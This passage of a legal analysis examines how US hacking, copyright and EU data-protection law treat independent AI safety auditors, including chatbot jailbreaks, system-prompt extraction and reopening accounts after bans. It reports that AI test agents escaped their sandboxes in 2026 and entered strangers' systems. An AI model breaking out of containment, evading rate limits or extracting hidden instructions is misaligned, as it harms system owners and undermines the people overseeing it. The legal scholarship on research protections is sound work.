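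The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote. It ruled only on "access" on the facts before it, not on whether anyone had authorization. It left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be gaining entry. This question matters because, as Wu points out, more and more agents run on their developers' servers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. FindLaw (2026) reported that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

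The decision strengthens the legal position of auditors who ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records a chatbot's answers. In an earlier case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a court declined to treat an extension's passive collection of data sent to users' computers as access to Meta's servers. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, auditors have a decent argument that only the volunteers access the chatbot, even if the extension also sends questions for them. But this moves the legal risk to the volunteers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users.

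### When a tested agent leaves the test

A researcher who runs an agent herself is its user, so the same reasoning can count against her. If she tests an agent in what she believes is a closed environment and it breaks into a stranger's server, she is the obvious candidate for the offender under the CFAA, because the agent isn't a person and can't be the offender itself.

The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in July 2026 led lawyers to examine whether US hacking law reaches the testing of a deployed model. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI's agents performed about 17,000 actions inside Hugging Face's systems in under two days. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. Its models entered the systems of three organizations, two of which hadn't noticed.

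The researcher's best defense is that she did not intend the access. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that the companies probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in. Cohen and colleagues see more danger under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switches off its safeguards and leaves it any route to the internet.

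That argument has a gap, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access must be intentional. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. A prosecutor would have to show that the researcher meant to get into the stranger's server, or persuade a court that starting the agent counted as intentional access.

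The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't quite cover a researcher who gives an agent a simulated network to attack, because that researcher hasn't chosen any outside target. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed a vehicle's system through a remote update that had unintended harmful effects. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach the car.

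If she saw in the logs that the agent was inside a stranger's system and let it continue, she could no longer say that the access was unintended. The same might be true if she had seen an earlier version escape and used the same setup again. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that before reducing any safeguards, they should record their risk assessment, their containment measures and who approved the test. An independent researcher can keep such a record too, though she may be the only person available to approve the test.

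Wu would settle questions about agents by asking whom the agent was acting for. This works for shopping, where the agent buys the toilet paper the user wants. It doesn't help much with an escaped agent, which has stopped doing the researcher's task and isn't acting for anyone else.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. Techdirt quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to bring charges if a Chinese company had run the July tests. An unaffiliated researcher can't assume that prosecutors would treat her the way they treat a large American developer.

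### The Justice Department's promise

Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under its definition, which copyright rules also use, the researcher must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The researcher must also use what they learn "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that type of device or service, or of its users.

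Much of this suits AUDIT. A chatbot is an online service, the researcher can plan her tests to avoid harm, and she wants to make chatbots safer for the people who use them. However, the word "safety" appears only in the condition on how she uses her findings, so what she tests for must still be a security flaw or vulnerability.

As under the European texts, dangerous answers fit best and biased ones fit badly, because a chatbot that gives worse career advice to women involves no intruder and no broken protection. Deceptive answers fall in between. It is a security problem if an attacker can make a chatbot lie to other customers, but not if the chatbot lies on its own. The word "solely" is also a problem for a researcher who looks for all three in one study, because a prosecutor could argue that security was only part of her purpose.

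The gap matters less while a researcher has valid accounts, because the same policy tells prosecutors not to bring charges just because someone broke a public website's terms, whatever her reason. It matters much more after the company has told her to stop. If she goes back to finish measuring racial bias, she probably can't point to the definition, though a researcher who got the same letter and went back to confirm a security flaw still could.

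*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* finds that the risk of federal prosecution has eased. But the Justice Department's charging policy is an instruction to its own lawyers, and Albert and colleagues warn that it "could change tomorrow". A constitutional challenge to the CFAA could proceed despite an earlier version of the policy because that version was plainly non-binding.

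### Private suits and state law

The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In a case like AUDIT, the company would have to prove a violation and at least $5,000 in loss. Loss under the Act includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service stopped. The cost of having a security team investigate a few suspicious accounts could reach $5,000 fairly quickly.

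In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court indicated that "loss" means technological harm of the kind hacking typically causes, and some courts have since relied on this to reject civil claims. If customers leave because an audit embarrassed the company, the lost income probably doesn't count as loss. A company that objects mainly to the publicity would have a better chance suing for breach of contract.

Companies sometimes describe unwelcome prompts as hacking. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times, which had sued it for copyright infringement, had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI said this in its defense and wasn't suing under the CFAA, but a researcher whose work consists of such prompts might reasonably consult a lawyer before publishing.

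States have their own hacking laws, and the federal policy doesn't bind state prosecutors. California's law matters most, since many AI companies are based there. McCarthy describes it as broader than the CFAA, although the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under it for the same reason as the federal one. The law is fairly favorable to auditors in one respect. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download files for customers who had a right to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that a person who may take the data doesn't violate California's law by taking it in a way the terms forbid. The researcher in AUDIT could make the same argument about her script, because the company gives its users the chatbot's answers. Her argument would be weaker for answers that contain other people's data.

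## Does data protection law treat a safety audit as scientific research?

When the chatbot in AUDIT gives the researcher a stranger's phone number, her position under hacking law depends on what the company allowed. The stranger also has rights under data protection law, and the company can't waive them. The GDPR relaxes several of its duties for scientific research, but its binding articles don't define the term. An experienced researcher who plans and publishes her audit carefully can probably qualify, but she would have to prove that she does. Qualifying would not in itself let her keep the most sensitive answers.

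### How personal data gets into an audit

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public or false. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real teacher, the answer is that teacher's personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything someone does with the data, including saving it and deleting it. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the "controller" and has to meet the GDPR's duties. In AUDIT, the researcher is the controller, even if she was looking for something else when the phone number appeared.

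Some audits require personal data from the start. A researcher testing whether a chatbot spreads false accusations has to ask it about real people. Collections of chatbot conversations like ShareChat contain whatever users typed, which can include details about a colleague or a sick parent who never used the chatbot.

Even the model file in INTERNALS could contain personal data. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of GDPR amendments, acknowledges that AI models may retain some of the personal data they were trained on. If someone can extract a person's details from the weights, a regulator might treat copying the file as processing personal data.

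The GDPR mainly covers controllers established in the EU. A researcher in Chicago falls under it only if she offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there, and counting a chatbot's harmful answers probably involves neither. So suppose the researcher in AUDIT lives in the EU. She can't use the exemption for purely personal or household activities, because she plans to publish her findings.

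### What research status would give her

The EDPB's draft guidelines set out the main reliefs, all of which depend on safeguards for the people concerned, such as removing names or replacing them with codes.

| Ordinary duty | Relief for scientific research | Value in AUDIT |
|---|---|---|
| Use data only in ways compatible with the purpose of collecting it | Research counts as compatible, without a separate test | Small at first, because she collects the data for the audit; larger if she reuses it later |
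| Delete data once it has served its purpose | Longer storage | She can keep answers for checking and for follow-up studies |
| Tell people that she holds their data | No duty if this is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research | Useful for a bare name, less so for a phone number |
| Erase data on request | She may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it | Hard to show for one answer among 50,000 |
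| Stop when a person objects | She may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest | Uncertain for a private auditor |

These reliefs are uneven. Relief from the duty to inform people, for example, is weakest when the leak is most serious. If the chatbot gives only the name "Maria Rossi", the researcher cannot tell which of thousands of women to contact, but if it adds a phone number, the researcher can call her. This relief also gives research little special treatment, because the GDPR offers the same exceptions to every controller and names research only as a leading example. Anyone who relies on them must still protect people in other ways, such as posting a public notice about the project.

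A researcher needs a good reason to refuse a request for erasure. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the guidelines, gives the example of an institute studying the history of an open-source program. A developer who has changed their first name asks the institute to erase the old one from its records. The institute may refuse, because altering the record would damage the history it is studying. The researcher in AUDIT rarely has such a need to keep the data. Once she has confirmed that a phone number is real, she can delete it and record that the chatbot disclosed one. Keeping a scrambled version wouldn't protect the owner much, since anyone can scramble every possible phone number and look for a match.

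The exception to the right to object may apply more broadly than its wording suggests. The public-interest task must have a basis in EU or national law, but the EDPB thinks this can include cases where a private controller's legitimate interest coincides with the public interest. An auditor who warns people about a widely used chatbot could make that argument, although according to the factsheet, controllers should interpret the exceptions on erasure and objection narrowly.

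### Sensitive data needs a separate permission

The GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and a few other matters unless an exception applies. Scientific research is not in itself an exception. The EDPB's draft describes three ways a researcher might proceed: the person's explicit consent, data the person has "manifestly made public", or an EU or national law that authorizes the research.

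Volunteers who donate their own chat histories can consent to a whole area of research if its details aren't settled yet. The EDPB calls this broad consent. But they can't consent for the friend whose depression they described to the chatbot. In AUDIT, the researcher doesn't know whom to ask for consent until the chatbot has already disclosed the information.

The exception for public data requires that the person the data describes published it. A politician who posts about her own faith probably meets this condition, but a patient whose diagnosis appeared in someone else's blog does not. An auditor who sees only the model's answer usually can't tell where the information came from. Even a shared chat link may not qualify, because the user may have created it to show one friend.

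That leaves national law, which varies by country. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows scientific research on sensitive data without consent if the data is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Whether her work counts as scientific research therefore matters more in Germany than it would under the GDPR alone. In a country without such a law, research status may not help her with sensitive data at all.

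The Council's June 2026 draft would give companies a new permission to process sensitive data that is "incidental and residual" in the development and technical operation of an AI system or model. A developer would have to try to keep such data out, remove any it discovers, and, where removal is impossible or manifestly disproportionate, stop the model from producing it. An outside auditor probably could not use this permission, because she neither develops nor operates the model. A researcher who discovered that a model discloses a memorized diagnosis might therefore have no permission to keep the evidence, even though the company could lawfully hold the same diagnosis.

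### What makes research scientific

Recital 159, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, is the closest the regulation comes to defining scientific research. It says that processing for scientific research "should be interpreted in a broad manner" and includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research as examples. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding on their own. The EDPB adds that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning", and has long required research projects to follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field.

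The 2026 draft turns this into six factors: method, ethics, verifiable results, independence, the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

One of the EDPB's examples is close in subject to AUDIT. A fictional start-up, GSPM AI, wants to study bias in generative AI models. It seeks money from a foundation that funds only research with established methods, ethical review and public results, and it forms a joint group with a university faculty. The university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners later publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that this is scientific research even though the company may use the results commercially.

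So a company's testing of an AI model for bias can count as scientific research, though nearly all the evidence in the example comes from institutions. The EDPB matches this evidence to only five factors and never mentions the project's potential to add to knowledge. In another example, a public agency's database of school records qualifies because it meets "several" of the factors. A project evidently doesn't have to meet every factor to qualify.

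### The six factors in AUDIT

The researcher in AUDIT has no funder, university partner, ethics board or accepted paper.

Sending 50,000 prompts to measure how often a safeguard fails is a systematic approach. The European Data Protection Board suggests a comprehensive research plan, and for exploratory work it accepts a stated objective instead of a hypothesis. The researcher should write the plan before sending the first prompt, because a regulator is unlikely to trust one written after a complaint.

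**Ethics.** The draft refers to the ethical standards of the field, including consent to take part, accountability and oversight. It doesn't say that an ethics board is the only way to meet them. But nobody oversees her, and her extra accounts and breaches of terms might count against her with a regulator. The people whose data appears in the leaked answers never agreed to take part. She could ask an outside expert to review the plan and keep a record of the objections, which would be better evidence of care than her own assurance.

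The work must be verifiable, which means that other people must be able to criticize the researcher's methods, data and conclusions, "normally following peer review". She can publish her prompts, code and failure rates without a journal, but the EDPB considers it appropriate to publish directly identifiable data only in certain fields, such as political science about politicians, or with consent.

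**Independence.** An independent researcher chooses her own questions and can publish what she likes, unlike an embedded assessor who has to accept redactions. The EDPB also puts its qualification test under this heading. If she has no doctorate, she needs proven experience or recognition in the field, or a qualified researcher to supervise her. Someone who has published several audits meets this test without a university post, but a talented beginner who works alone does not. The test seems out of place under independence, since a doctorate doesn't make anyone harder to pressure.

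Her objective is for the public to know how the chatbot behaves, which contributes to general knowledge and wellbeing. A bug bounty payment wouldn't change this, because the draft permits a commercial interest alongside the public one.

**Contribution.** Failure rates for a chatbot that millions of people use are probably new knowledge. The draft notes that independent experts can assess a project's merit, for example during a grant application, but doesn't require this. The researcher would find it harder to show a contribution if she were repeating someone else's audit on the same model, although other scientists need such repetitions to trust the first result.

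The researcher in AUDIT probably won't get the presumption for meeting all six factors, because she has little evidence on ethics and may have a gap in her qualifications. Without it, she would have to justify her claim herself. Her case gets stronger with each factor she meets, and a record of earlier audits, a dated plan and published methods would make it respectable. The factsheet advises organizations to document how they meet the factors, and she can do this without an institution, though it takes some paperwork.

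These factors are still provisional. The EDPB's consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*, 2026), and by early December the EDPB did not appear to have adopted a final version. CIPL (2026), a privacy policy think tank, welcomed the draft as a step toward legal certainty because countries interpret the research rules differently. National regulators will presumably follow the final text, but it won't bind courts.

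### The fight over a definition in the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a binding definition of scientific research in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reproduces the text. The definition covers any research "which can also support innovation", provided that the work adds to scientific knowledge or applies existing knowledge in novel ways, aims to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follows the ethical standards of its area. A commercial interest does not disqualify the research. Most of AUDIT would easily meet this definition, since the text doesn't mention qualifications, independence or verifiable results.

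According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the proposal's changes for research in a joint opinion of February 2026 but recommended a clearer definition.

European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil society groups, objected that large companies could use the definition to develop and optimize AI products under rules meant for science in the public interest. Research is presumed compatible with the original purpose of collecting data, and EDRi also objected that the Commission wanted to state that this holds without the usual compatibility test. EDRi fears that the two changes together would let companies reuse data on a large scale.

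This is a strong argument for a narrow definition, because each exemption for a researcher takes a right away from somebody else. A person may be unable to have her data erased, or may never hear that anyone holds it, because of research she didn't choose to join. The presumption also helps an AI company much more than its critics. The company already stores millions of conversations that people typed for their own reasons, whereas the researcher in AUDIT has to collect her data from scratch.

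EDRi's case is weaker on how much the law would change. Recital 159 already covers technological development and privately funded research, and the GDPR already contains the presumption of compatibility. A company would still need a legal basis and safeguards. But moving broad language from a recital into an article would make that language harder for a regulator to reject.

At first EDRi seemed to have won. In a draft of 20 February, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the definition and kept only a recital about signs of scientific research, such as a systematic approach. EDRi welcomed the removal of the definition in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

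The definition returned to the text in April. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), several governments had asked for one, and the new version drew on guidelines the EDPB had issued two days earlier. By June, the text required research to be autonomous and independent, add to scientific knowledge, contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing, follow the methods and ethics of its field, and produce verifiable and transparent results, while the reference to commercial interest had moved to a recital.

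The difference from the guidelines that matters most for independent researchers is that neither the June definition nor its recital mentions a doctorate or professional recognition. The recital also accepts research in "academic, industry and other settings". The EDPB could still read qualifications into the word "independent", as its own draft does. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council's compromise from the opposite side to EDRi, arguing that it moved much of the promised reform into recitals and EDPB guidance and left the EDPB stronger.

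The governments were due to agree their position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the industry association AAVIT. They reached agreement on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, welcomes the progress in the Council's mandate. It asks for a definition of research that is based on the nature and methods of the work, whatever its practical use, and that recognizes exploratory and reproducibility research. Recognizing these two kinds of research would help auditors, who often don't know what they will find and sometimes need to repeat a test.

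None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the mandate is the governments' opening position for negotiations with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two members leading Parliament's work, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's definition largely unchanged in their joint draft of June 2026 but have since proposed opposing definitions. Wyber explains that Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Kaljurand's removes the sentence on commercial interest and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

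Some other amendments concern AI directly. One group would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if the general conditions are met. Another group, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude developing, training or optimizing AI. The exclusion is aimed at companies that build models, and a person who only tests a finished chatbot could argue that she does none of those things. She would be safer if the text made this explicit. A company's safety team would have more trouble making that argument, because it tests a model to improve it.

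Kaljurand's version suggests that a definition can protect data subjects without shutting out people like the researcher in AUDIT. It would exclude much corporate product development because of its purpose, which an unpaid audit for the public does not share. A company with a hundred PhDs on its staff could easily pass a qualification test that a careful outsider would struggle to meet. Wyber, whose organization represents researchers, universities and libraries, prefers a clear definition to having regulators decide the boundary case by case, and he expects it to become a reference point for other EU laws, including copyright.

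### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since added its own definition of scientific research. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the term covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, and whether or not it is commercial. British law also permits the use of sensitive data in research that is in the public interest, subject to safeguards, including that the research must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress.

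The researcher in AUDIT would find this test easier to meet than the EDPB's. She would have to persuade a regulator or judge that a reasonable person would call her work scientific, but the definition doesn't require any qualifications. Britain's privacy rule is therefore one of the more favourable for her, although its hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act, is one of the harsher ones. The same wording also benefits companies, and EDRi's objection would apply to it at least as strongly.

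The California Consumer Privacy Act defines research as scientific analysis, systematic study and observation, including basic or applied research designed to contribute to public or scientific knowledge. The work must also comply with other ethics and privacy laws. The researcher in AUDIT probably doesn't need to meet this definition, because the Act regulates for-profit companies that pass certain thresholds for revenue or for trade in personal data, and the researcher is an unpaid individual. A company that the Act does cover needs a consumer's informed consent, among other conditions, to keep data for research after that consumer asks for its deletion.

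| Text | Systematic method | Ethical standards | Independence | Verifiable results | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB draft guidelines, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or supervision |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK Act, 2025 | Only as part of "scientific" | Not in the definition | No | Not in the definition | No |
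| California Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

### If the audit is not research

An audit that doesn't count as scientific research can still be lawful. Every controller, including a recognized scientist, needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and vetted access to platform data under the Digital Services Act doesn't remove that requirement. For a private auditor, the most likely basis is legitimate interests. She must have a genuine and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people whose data she uses don't outweigh hers.

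Research status helps with that last step, because the EDPB lets controllers give significant weight to genuine science. Without that status, she can still point to the public's interest in knowing that a chatbot is dangerous. The Council's June draft gives her some support, because it recommends that controllers weighing interests in the context of AI consider the benefit to society of detecting bias or ensuring "accurate and safe outputs". The drafters had developers in mind, but the reasoning applies equally well to an outside tester. According to Cornelißen, the October mandate also adds an article on relying on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

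The researcher would then have to meet the ordinary duties. These would hinder most of AUDIT very little, because she can measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm without keeping anybody's name. Her script could mask names and numbers as the answers arrive, and she could post a notice about the study. If someone objected, she would have to stop using that person's data unless she had compelling grounds to continue, but losing a few answers from a sample of 50,000 would make little difference. Masking would be a bigger problem in an audit of how often the chatbot leaks personal details, because it would remove the details she wants to study. Legitimate interests also don't lift the prohibition on using sensitive data.

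Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression where they are necessary. These exemptions can cover almost all of the GDPR's main duties. Britain has a comparable exemption for people who process data with a view to publishing journalistic or academic material, if they reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that complying with the ordinary rule would be incompatible with their purpose.

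A researcher can be a journalist in this sense without working for a newspaper. In *Satamedia* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that activities are journalistic if their object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium. In *Buivids* (2019), it held that a man who filmed police officers in a station and put the video on YouTube might qualify even though he was not a professional journalist, but that not everything on the internet is journalism. An auditor who writes up a chatbot's failures for the public has a plausible claim to the exemption, but she would have to check her own country's law because member states have drawn the exemptions differently. It is less clear what "academic expression" covers when the writer has no academic post.

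The nonprofit in OUTPUTS would have a weaker case. Satamedia and a partner company published the tax details of about 1.2 million Finns in bulk. The Finnish courts later decided that this was not journalism, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Finland could forbid it. A public file of 200,000 chatbot answers, with people's details still in them, looks more like those tax lists than like a news story that quotes a few examples. The nonprofit could remove the details before publishing, or keep the full dataset in a controlled archive and admit only researchers with a suitable project, as the agency with the school records does in the EDPB's example.

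## Does the law on digital locks allow the study of a model's internals?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. INTERNALS involves such a lock because the model on the researcher's phone is encrypted, but AUDIT doesn't clearly involve one. American law probably lets the INTERNALS researcher decrypt the model to look for a security flaw, but not just to learn how it works. Under European law, a contract can't take away users' right to study software, but it is unsettled whether a model's weights count as software.

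### What the ban covers

Ordinary copyright law restricts what people do with a work, such as copying or publishing it, while Section 1201 restricts how they get access to it. A critic who breaks the encryption on a film to quote ten seconds of it can violate the section even if the quotation is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, the Federal Circuit held that access violates the section only if it bears some reasonable relationship to the rights that copyright protects. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

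The statute defines circumvention as decrypting an encrypted work, descrambling a scrambled one, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a technical measure without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must also control access "effectively", meaning that people ordinarily can't reach the work without applying information, a process or a treatment that the owner has authorized, such as a password or decryption key.

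A copyright owner can sue for actual losses or for $200 to $2,500 per act. Prosecutors can bring charges only if someone acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an unpaid researcher mostly risks a lawsuit. Section 1201 also bans making or distributing tools designed mainly to get past digital locks.

### Three exemptions for researchers

Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into the section, two of which concern research. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Librarian first granted one for good-faith security research in 2015 and has since loosened it.

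| Exemption | Purpose | Access | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption research, permanent | Finding flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works, to advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products | A lawfully obtained copy | The researcher must need to break the lock, try in good faith to get permission first, and break no other law |
| Security testing, permanent | Solely testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw | Permission from the owner or operator of the computer | The researcher must break no other law; courts consider whether she used the results only for the owner's security or shared them with the developer |
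| Good-faith security research, three years at a time | Solely testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a computer program | A lawfully acquired device, or permission from the system's owner or operator | The setting must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must mainly serve security or safety and not help anyone infringe copyright |

The encryption exemption gives some weight to who the researcher is. A court considers whether she studies, works in or has experience with encryption, how she shared her results, and whether and when she told the copyright owner about them. The three-year exemption has no such test. The Justice Department borrowed that exemption's definition for its policy on hacking charges.

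Both permanent exemptions require the research to comply with other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so if it is unclear whether the research violates that Act, it is also unclear whether the exemptions apply. The Librarian of Congress dropped that condition from the three-year exemption in 2021. Researchers who rely on the three-year exemption can still face claims under other laws, and the exemption doesn't lift the ban on distributing tools for breaking digital locks.

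### The 2023 petition for AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 for an exemption that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation to the Librarian, devotes more than thirty pages to the request.

Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearing. HackerOne and two policy groups, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, supported his request, as did academics including Klyman and Longpre. They wanted the exemption to cover harmful outputs in general and every kind of AI system. They argued that the existing security exemption might not cover research on bias.

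The opponents were mostly concerned about entertainment and apps. They included the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, an app developers' association, and a coalition of film, music, news and video game companies. Because manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, the opponents feared that an exemption for AI research would let people break the locks on films. They also said that the supporters hadn't identified any actual digital locks, only terms of service.

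The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) is the transcript of a video hearing on 17 April. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described a researcher who loses her account while testing a system for discrimination. She opens another with a new email address and perhaps a new credit card, although the terms allow only one account per person. David Taylor, representing the DVD licensing body, answered that the only way he knew to circumvent a password was by brute force, and that nobody was proposing this.

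Morgan Reed of the app developers' association said that someone who tests a system without warning the company is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker". He asked whether researchers wanted protection from copyright claims or to stop companies from blocking them. Geiger replied, correctly, that companies would still be legally free to suspend accounts. An exemption would therefore do little for the researcher in Geiger's own example.

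The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, went further and supported an exemption.

### Why the Register refused

The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. She recommended refusing the petition anyway, because the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms and section 1201 probably didn't prohibit the testing. The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

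The U.S. Copyright Office considered three supposed locks. The first was the account login, which it called a classic access control. Hacking the login system could violate section 1201, but the researchers described using valid passwords. Most trial courts have held that entering a valid password doesn't bypass anything, even if the person had no right to use it. The Office therefore concluded that opening a new account after a ban is not circumvention, though it said in a footnote that this "is not an approval of this conduct".

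Rate limits, which block users who send too many requests in a given period, did not meet the definition of an access control for a different reason. An access control grants access when a user supplies information, whereas a user complies with a rate limit by sending fewer requests. A script that slows down after an error message is closer to complying with the limit than to evading it. Switching network addresses to avoid a limit looked more like evasion, but the Register found no circumvention there either, though she called the record thin.

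She was most doubtful about treating a chatbot's safeguards as locks. Companies filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions, and train models to refuse some requests. None of these safeguards requires a key, since a nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

NTIA agreed with nearly all of this. It disagreed about jailbreaks that obtain a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives the model. NTIA argued that if the model's training normally keeps it from revealing those instructions, a user who gets them has circumvented a technical measure. This example is stronger than most of the prompts in AUDIT because a system prompt, unlike a racist answer, is an existing text in which a company might hold copyright.

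The researchers' own evidence weakened their claim that section 1201 deters research. They had written that the "risk of losing account access by itself may dissuade" people from this work, and the U.S. Copyright Office quoted the sentence with emphasis on "by itself". The Office also cited Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor paper for the point that legal protection alone doesn't prevent suspensions. NTIA responded that a user agreement doesn't make section 1201 harmless, because breaking the agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating the statute. That is sensible, since two threats can deter someone more than one threat can. But the supporters gave no example of a project that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201, and an exemption can't help with research that section 1201 doesn't prohibit.

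The Register would also have had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no right to use. Running a large AI model costs money, and heavy unauthorized use might make companies less able to offer free or cheap services.

Supporters could reasonably call this refusal a partial win. An exemption would have lasted three years and come with conditions on purpose and conduct, whereas the Register's reading has no expiry date and covers tests for bias as well as security. One of her reasons against the exemption was that it might imply that other researchers were breaking the law when they probably weren't. In AUDIT, the researcher can cite the recommendation if the company claims that her extra accounts or harmful prompts violated section 1201. But a court would not have to follow it, and it doesn't protect her from claims under the terms of service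 or the CFAA.

It also does little to help her study a model's internals. The Register analyzed only "Software as a Service", meaning programs that run on a company's servers. She noted that the proposed wording could cover phones, but its supporters hadn't discussed any research on them.

### The 2027 round

The next three-year round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) summarizes a notice of 28 October 2026, in which the Register announced that she would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research among the exemptions that people asked to renew. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will remain in force until October 2030.

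The Office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. The investment newsletter article *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) identifies six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair, and two about video games. None of these six concerns AI research, but one of the four that the article doesn't name could.

Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Hearings are in the spring. But the deadline for proposing a new exemption was 24 August 2026, so if none of the ten classes covers AI research, an exemption for it probably can't take effect before the following round ends in 2030.

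Renewal is not automatic, either. Makers of medical devices opposed the repair exemption with new evidence, and its supporters now have to justify it from the beginning. In 2024, nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let disabled people play video games with alternative controllers, so it didn't come up for renewal. A researcher who plans a long study under the security exemption depends on somebody petitioning to renew it.

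### INTERNALS under American law

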